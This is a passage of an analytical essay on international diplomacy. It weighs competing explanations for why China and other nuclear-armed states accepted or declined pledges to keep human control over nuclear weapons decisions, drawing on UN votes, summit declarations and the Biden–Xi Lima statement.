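India distinguished more clearly between the principle and the resolution's text. India (2025) told the committee that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". It abstained on the grounds that states do not share an understanding of some of the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, compares the resolution with a statement India made in 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and finds that both express the conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

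Indian analysts have suggested why a government might believe in human control of nuclear weapons and still avoid pledging it. ORF sees little sign that New Delhi will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, but it urges India to upgrade its command systems, partly because other nuclear-armed states are changing their positions on AI. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and each of the three governments has reason to watch which options the others keep open.

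Pakistan argued that the resolution was too narrow. According to the UN transcript, its representative said the risks go beyond command systems, because AI decision-support tools and fully autonomous weapons could cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. The representative also complained that the sponsors had overlooked differences in what nuclear-armed states publish about their command systems. China had made a similar argument about transparency a day earlier, when explaining its vote on Japan's draft.

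### Russia's case for leaving the subject to nuclear powers

Russia was the only state to argue outright that nuclear powers should take the lead. Its representative called it "counterproductive" to separate AI in nuclear forces from the wider subject of strategic stability. According to the UN transcript, the representative said any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations because governments had not yet agreed on what AI is or what "human control" means. The representative concluded that such discussions should take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential".

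The point about definitions is sound, since all three wordings of the pledge leave open how much a person must do. Switzerland voted yes but raised a related problem. Its representative said the text did not take account of what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, or set out concretely how the follow-up work should proceed.

But missing definitions are a reason to write some, as the Assembly had asked, and don't show who should do it. The five nuclear-weapon states could start by adding "human control" to their own glossary. Russia's position also shifted, from calling the subject premature in October 2025 to telling the NPT review conference in May 2026 that a reference to human control was unnecessary.

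It is also unclear which countries Russia would include. Its phrase "among nuclear powers" covers India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, none of which takes part in the P5 process. India told the committee that being a nuclear-weapon state is not "a status for others to grant". North Korea, explaining its votes on other drafts, likewise said it had not acquired nuclear weapons to win recognition. Talks among all nine would raise the question of whether the five accept the other four as equals, so any discussion would probably involve only the five, or two or three of them.

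### The same habit in other votes

In the same session, nuclear powers also defended their control over wording on other subjects. Brazil and Norway had proposed a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. Russia refused to take part, and its representative said that Moscow would give no weight to anything the group wrote without Russian experts and that negotiators would have to start from scratch. France voted for the group but noted that its conclusions could not bind states that later negotiate a disarmament treaty. Pakistan also voted in favour but maintained that only such a treaty can set verification rules.

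Many governments want a single global treaty in which nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The United States used the argument against such a treaty, and its representative said a "one size fits all approach" was "problematic if not impossible". China uses the same argument against uniform rules on transparency.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a general resolution on military AI, which set up informal exchanges among states in Geneva. The UN's report lists the five states that voted against it and the five that abstained. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are on neither list, although all five had withheld support from resolution 80/23. They seem to accept the United Nations as a place to discuss military AI, but not as a place to set terms for AI in nuclear command.

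The comparison is limited because the general resolution covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, which addresses the Western complaint about balance, and its sponsors demanded nothing of anyone's nuclear systems. The five governments may have been reacting to demands about nuclear systems more than to the subject.

Both analyses interpret the vote this way. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. ORF attributes the opposition to a wish to avoid commitments that could later constrain strategy. It adds that nuclear-armed states have meanwhile tried to build their own consensus around a "loosely defined set of limits". That description fits both the Lima pledge and the broad wording fairly well.

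### Objections from states without nuclear weapons

According to the UN transcript, Egypt's representative told the committee that Mexico had brought a matter to the United Nations that concerns most of the international community. Egypt wanted an urgent discussion, based on scientific evidence, of AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe went further, arguing that nuclear-weapon states should account for their disarmament obligations "to the entire international community" through the NPT review conferences.

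Both statements rest on an objection that the nuclear powers did not answer. A launch caused by a faulty warning system would harm countries that have no nuclear weapons and no seat in the P5 process. Governments at risk from a system have a claim to ask who controls it, even if they cannot say how it should work.

Australia took a middle position. It voted for the resolution and welcomed the pressure for human control, but described the nuclear-weapon states as "ultimately responsible for managing these risks" and essential to any future discussion. This supports including those states, which is a weaker claim than Russia's, under which other states would mostly wait for the result.

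### Status and bargaining in China's case

If nuclear powers generally settle such pledges among themselves, that would explain why China did not support Mexico's text, but not why it made a pledge to Washington two months after declining to join 61 governments in Seoul. A version of this view specific to China does explain the pledge to Washington, because it holds that the pledge is valuable and that Beijing should not give it away.

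Part of the Lima pledge's value to China is status. The two presidents made it as equals, and neither asked the other to meet a standard his own country had already met. In Seoul, China would have been one of 62 governments endorsing the document, most of which have no nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who wants the world to see China as the equal of the United States gains from the Lima pledge but almost nothing from the Seoul document.

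The pledge could also be useful in bargaining. American officials asked for it publicly in 2024, so Beijing knew Washington wanted it. If China had joined an open list in September, it would have had nothing left to offer on the subject when the presidents met in November. The sequence of events fits this explanation, since China reportedly refused an American request and then stayed out of the Seoul text before it agreed in Lima. China has also linked nuclear talks to other disputes, as when it suspended arms control consultations over Taiwan.

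Analysts only partly support this argument. Sethi and Samudra called human responsibility for nuclear use a bargaining chip, but they were referring to the nuclear-armed states as a group rather than China specifically. The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang, who wanted political statements from the five nuclear-weapon states, treated such pledges as a matter for those states but did not suggest that China should get something in return. Neither Mennesson and Harjani nor ORF attributes the Lima pledge to status or exchange.

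The timing makes it unlikely that China bargained hard over the sentence. Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting, and Biden had about nine weeks left in office. A government seeking concessions would normally wait for the incoming administration, which would have time to deliver them. Neither government's account presents the sentence as part of an exchange, and the consultations with the United States that China had suspended did not resume. Beijing may have wanted to set a baseline for dealing with the next administration, or may have seen no disadvantage in agreeing to the sentence.

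This objection is weaker against the argument from status, since even a joint pledge with an outgoing president presents the two countries as equals. But nuclear equality with the United States is awkward for Beijing, because its demand that Washington and Moscow disarm first depends on its arsenal being much smaller than theirs. The Lima sentence avoids this problem by treating the two countries alike without mentioning the size of their forces.

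China also appears to have cooperated less with the other nuclear powers than this view implies. The American representative told the First Committee that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's failure to engage, not a shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements". That is a rival's account, but there is also no public sign that China, as chair of the P5 process, offered the Lima sentence to the other three members.

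### Where the habit breaks down

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the nine nuclear-armed states, have not limited such pledges to nuclear powers. They offered the broad wording to all parties to the NPT in 2022 and endorsed it in Seoul in 2024 alongside dozens of states that have no nuclear weapons.

A defender of the view can reply that the three nuclear powers wrote the sentence in the Seoul text themselves. When Mexico wrote a different sentence a year later, all three voted against it. This evidence suggests that nuclear powers insist on choosing the wording of such pledges but will sometimes make them alongside other states.

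The American vote in 2025 may also have had a cause unrelated to nuclear weapons. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor. The Arms Control Association quotes the American objection that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI. An administration that rejected the general resolution would probably have rejected Mexico's resolution too, whatever it thought about nuclear command. France and the United Kingdom had no such policy, so their votes are better evidence of how nuclear powers usually vote.

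China's votes on conventional weapons also cast doubt on this view. On 1 December 2025, China abstained on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which 164 states supported. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. Nuclear status has little to do with autonomous weapons, so China's caution about texts of this kind must have at least one other source. A likely one is that China prefers to negotiate on autonomous weapons under the conventional weapons treaty, where it can block a text.

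The three Western powers wrote a sentence they could accept and then invited others to adopt it. China could have done the same if it cared only about choosing the words. It has had its own sentence since Lima, but when it reported that sentence to the NPT parties in April 2026, it did not ask them to endorse it. A wish to control the wording cannot explain this, because the parties could have endorsed the sentence without changing it.

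## How the explanations fare against the record

On the authorship view, China accepts human control of nuclear weapons but objects to Western authors and to forums outside the United Nations. On the content view, China objects to the wider wordings because they would restrict its use of AI or expose its command systems. On the nuclear-powers view, states with nuclear weapons insist on their own wording and settle such pledges among themselves.

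The table compares China's response to seven texts with what someone who held each view would have expected, knowing only the text, its authors and the forum. The nuclear-powers view makes no prediction for texts that do not mention nuclear weapons.

| Text | What China did | Authorship view | Content view | Nuclear-powers view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement, 2022 | Stayed out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
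| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Stay out | Endorse | No forecast |
| US declaration on military AI, November 2023 version | Stayed out | Stay out | Could go either way | No forecast |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Stayed out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, 2024 | Agreed | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Abstained | Vote yes | Abstain or vote no | Abstain or vote no |
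| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Stayed out | Stay out | Could go either way | No forecast |

The authorship view fails in two cases. China endorsed the Call to Action even though a NATO member hosted the summit, and it abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23 even though Mexico wrote and introduced the text. Neither the content view nor the nuclear-powers view has a clear failure, but the nuclear-powers view covers only four of the seven texts.

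The table is less decisive than these tallies suggest. All three views lead to the same forecast for the three-power statement, the Blueprint and the Lima pledge, so the cases that journalists cite most often don't help us choose between the views. The Call to Action and resolution 80/23 both count against the authorship view, but neither helps us choose between the other two.

The content view is also loose enough to fit either outcome, since its supporters can call a text harmless after China joins it and burdensome after China declines. The A Coruña document's audit trails, for example, could worry a secretive government, but REAIM made its confidence-building measures voluntary, so someone applying the view beforehand could reasonably have predicted either decision.

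Seven cases are few, and they are not independent. Three come from one series of summits, and a government that declined in Seoul had one more reason to decline in A Coruña. In four of the seven, China simply did not join, and governments stay off lists for ordinary reasons, such as late instructions, disagreement between ministries or a belief that the document does not matter. Some of the inconsistency may also come from how China's foreign ministry divides work between departments rather than from strategy. Lima and resolution 80/23 deserve the most weight, because China published the words of the first and cast and explained a vote on the second.

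### Western-hosted texts on AI in general

On 1 November 2023 China joined one declaration on AI from Western governments but not another. At Bletchley Park in England, it agreed to the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The participants recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. China did not join the declaration on military AI that the United States relaunched the same day.

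The United Kingdom had hosted the first event and written the broad wording with France and the United States a year earlier, so China evidently had no rule against signing texts from those governments. A defender of the authorship view could answer that a summit host must bargain with its guests, whereas Washington settled its declaration with likely supporters and then invited others to sign. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the objection from Western authorship to a lack of consultation.

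China signed another such text fifteen months later, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Dozens of countries there called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). The signatories included China, France and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government declined, citing national security and "global governance". China therefore accepted a French-hosted text that the United States and Britain, two of the countries that wrote the broad wording, refused.

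Both documents mainly concern civilian AI, and China gave up little by signing them, so they cannot show how Beijing treats Western texts on weapons. The Call to Action is better evidence because it concerned armed forces and China endorsed it, though all three documents are vague.

In November 2026 France hosted a third text, and this time China was absent. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds that they agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information on serious incidents. The text covers misuses of AI such as making nuclear weapons, but not the control of existing arsenals.

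Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that neither China nor the United States signed. Stanciuc counts six signatory states and the Dutch government lists nine, but neither count includes China. With so few signatories, China's absence is hardly unusual, and the list does not show which governments France had asked to sign.

The two Paris texts follow the same pattern as the REAIM summits. In each case, China joined the vague text and stayed out of the more detailed one, although the same government or summit series was behind both. This could be because China prefers vague texts, or because it cooled towards such gatherings in general after 2023. Its February 2025 signature counts somewhat against the second explanation, because it came five months after China declined to join the Seoul text.

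### Two resolutions on the same day

The best-matched pair is two resolutions that the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. Mexico sponsored one on nuclear command, and the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a general one on military AI.

China abstained on Mexico's text. It almost certainly voted for the general one, which passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the UN report. China was not among the opponents or abstainers, and although 16 members did not vote, it cast votes on other drafts at the same meeting. It had also sent in its views in response to the 2024 version.

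China accepted the text from two American allies and withheld its support from the one whose sponsors are all outside NATO, the reverse of what the authorship view would suggest. The difference must be in the content. In the general resolution, according to the Arms Control Association, the Assembly urged states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting to exchange views. In Mexico's text, it made a demand about the command systems of particular countries.

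The two votes cannot show whether the nuclear subject or the demand deterred China. A third vote that day suggests that the nuclear subject was not essential to China's reluctance. China abstained on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, even though the Assembly called for work in China's preferred forum, asking the parties to the conventional weapons treaty to complete the elements of a future agreement. China may have abstained because the text also encouraged talks elsewhere, or because it pointed towards negotiations on actual limits.

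### Whether China accepts the principle when the text is not Western

China accepted the principle of human control in the Lima statement and recalled that statement in its April 2026 report to the NPT parties. This is the firmest evidence in the record, because Beijing published the words itself both times. It shows that China does not reject human control of nuclear weapons as such. But it does not show that Western authorship kept China from accepting the other two wordings, since the Lima wording is also the narrowest of the three.

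Resolution 80/23 is a better test because it kept the wide scope but had no Western authors. If authorship had been the only problem, China should have voted yes. It abstained, citing the sensitivity of command systems. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the French and British policy, which might support the authorship explanation, but it also took note of China's pledge, and the Chinese representative complained about neither passage.

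A newer text is a weaker test of the explanations. Xi, Putin and Trump issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, so China was both the host and an author. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reaffirms, in the last of its four short points, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It also promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI or human control.

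Britain and France were not parties to this text, and China could have proposed the Lima sentence for it. But Russia also had to agree, and in May it had told the NPT conference that a reference to human control was unnecessary. Russian resistance, Chinese indifference or a wish to keep the declaration short could each explain the omission.

Experts told GZERO in 2024 that China had signalled support for keeping powerful weapons under human control but had avoided direct official statements. The Lima meeting changed this only in part. China has still not made the nuclear pledge in its own name, which an objection to foreign-drafted texts cannot explain.

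### Whether the scope of the wording is the dividing line

China accepted the decision wording and did not support any of the three texts with a wider scope: the three-power statement, the Blueprint and resolution 80/23. This record fits the scope explanation exactly, but in two of the three cases the authors changed along with the scope. Western governments wrote the broad wording, and no other government has publicly offered it to China. Only the General Assembly vote combined a wide scope with non-Western authors. The direct evidence that scope matters is therefore China's abstention in that vote and its short explanation.

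The opposite combination, a multilateral text limited to the decision wording, has not been tested. The NPT conference came close to testing it in May 2026, when one draft of the final document called for human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons. The conference president dropped the reference before any government had to accept or reject it.

In 2024, China reportedly refused a private American request on human control before the Seoul summit, then agreed to the Lima sentence in November. The wording of that request is not public, but it could settle much of the question. If Washington asked for the decision wording, China rejected and then accepted the same promise within months, which scope could not explain. The reason would have to be timing, status or the form of the request. If Washington asked for the broad wording, as the State Department official Paul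 Dean publicly did in May, the refusal and later agreement would be good evidence for the content view. Supporters of either reading can cite the episode, so neither should rely on it.

Describing the understanding after Shenzhen, Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. If Xi did agree, China is willing to have a pledge cover more kinds of weapons, but not more of the steps before and after the decision. Only Washington has described the understanding this way, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

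China's votes on individual paragraphs are also evidence about scope. China opposed Japan's disarmament draft as a whole, but the UN record shows that it voted for one preambular paragraph, voted against two others and abstained on another. Chinese diplomats can clearly distinguish between the parts of a text they dislike. On Mexico's draft, they abstained on both paragraphs put to a separate vote, including the seemingly harmless one that placed the subject on the next agenda. This suggests reluctance about the whole subject of AI in nuclear command. That reluctance is consistent with the content view, but also with the view that nuclear powers dislike discussing their systems at the United Nations.

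The scope of a nuclear pledge cannot explain why China did not join the November 2023 version of the American declaration or the A Coruña document, since neither has a clause on nuclear weapons. The content view can account for both absences only if China also dislikes practical commitments on military AI in general. The authorship view explains them more simply, particularly the absence from the American declaration, which left each state to carry out the measures itself.

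Even the authorship view does not easily explain A Coruña. The endorsers described REAIM as a state-led initiative meant to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives", and noted the General Assembly's resolutions and the expert talks under the conventional weapons treaty. This partly met China's wish to keep the United Nations at the centre, but China may have found it insufficient because the text still came from a meeting outside the UN.

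### Whether China differs from the other nuclear powers

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against resolution 80/23, while China, the only other state that the NPT recognises as a nuclear power, abstained. This split may not be specific to AI. According to the UN record, the five states voted the same way in the First Committee that afternoon on a resolution to speed up nuclear disarmament, proposed by Egypt, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. On a draft about help for the victims of nuclear weapons and tests, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted no, while China and the United States abstained.

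China therefore probably cast a milder vote on Mexico's text because it usually does so on disarmament resolutions with wide support among developing countries, whose goodwill it wants. It does not always do this. For example, it voted against the resolution on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But the pattern weakens any claim that Beijing abstained because it is more committed to human control than the others.

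China abstained on both resolutions but voted differently on their individual paragraphs. On the disarmament resolution, it voted for two of the three paragraphs put to a separate vote and against the third, so its abstention on the whole text balanced support and opposition. On Mexico's AI resolution, it supported neither of the two paragraphs put to a separate vote. By this measure, China was cooler towards the AI resolution than towards the disarmament resolution, which the other four also opposed.

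India and Pakistan are closest to China's position. All three abstained on the resolution as a whole, and have accepted that humans must decide on nuclear use but have not promised human involvement in every critical step. India and Pakistan repeated the principle when they explained their votes, but China did not. China was the exception among the five recognised nuclear powers, but not among all nuclear-armed states, since two of its neighbours behaved much as it did.

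Neither comparison gives much support to the idea that nuclear powers make such pledges only with one another. Three Western nuclear powers gave their endorsement in Seoul, which shows that nuclear status did not prevent China from joining. None of the nine nuclear powers voted for resolution 80/23, so they do share a refusal to let others set terms for their command systems. The content view would lead us to expect the same refusal, because all nine have systems to protect.

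China and the United States have become more alike in that both stayed out of the A Coruña document and the Paris Call, but their motives appear to differ. The American absences fit the Trump administration's opposition to what it calls global governance of AI, whereas Chinese officials ask for more of it, provided it runs through the United Nations.

### What a combination explains

Content and authorship together explain more of the record than either does alone. On this account, China does not endorse promises that cover warning, analysis or communications, whoever writes them. Whether it joins narrower texts depends partly on who wrote them and in which forum.

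This would explain why China could endorse the Call to Action, whose vague promises were easy to keep, but declined the American declaration, which was mild but written by Washington. It would also explain China's response to Mexico. The subject of command systems would have led Beijing to withhold support, while the sponsors and the forum gave it reasons to abstain politely and explain itself. In Seoul, both the subject and the setting would have given it reason to withhold support.

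The account does not explain why China has not issued the Lima sentence in its own name or offered it to the other NPT parties, since neither content nor authorship prevents either step. The argument about status may help explain this, because if Beijing values the sentence for having made the promise as an equal of the United States, it would gain little by offering it to everyone. The evidence for this argument is mostly the order of events in 2024, and no Chinese official has said so. Inattention would also explain why China has taken neither step.

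With three motives available, almost any response to the seven texts would fit at least one of them, so the combination should not get much credit for covering all seven. A more useful test is to remove each view in turn. Without the content view, China's abstention on 80/23 and its stated reason would be hard to understand. Without the authorship view, the American declaration would be the main case left unexplained, and A Coruña would be less clear. Removing the general form of the nuclear-powers view would change little, because the content view already covers the same votes.

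The content view combines two motives, secrecy and a wish to automate. The evidence for the first is stronger, because Chinese representatives have openly defended secrecy at the United Nations, while the evidence for a wish to automate comes from articles by Chinese specialists and from American estimates.
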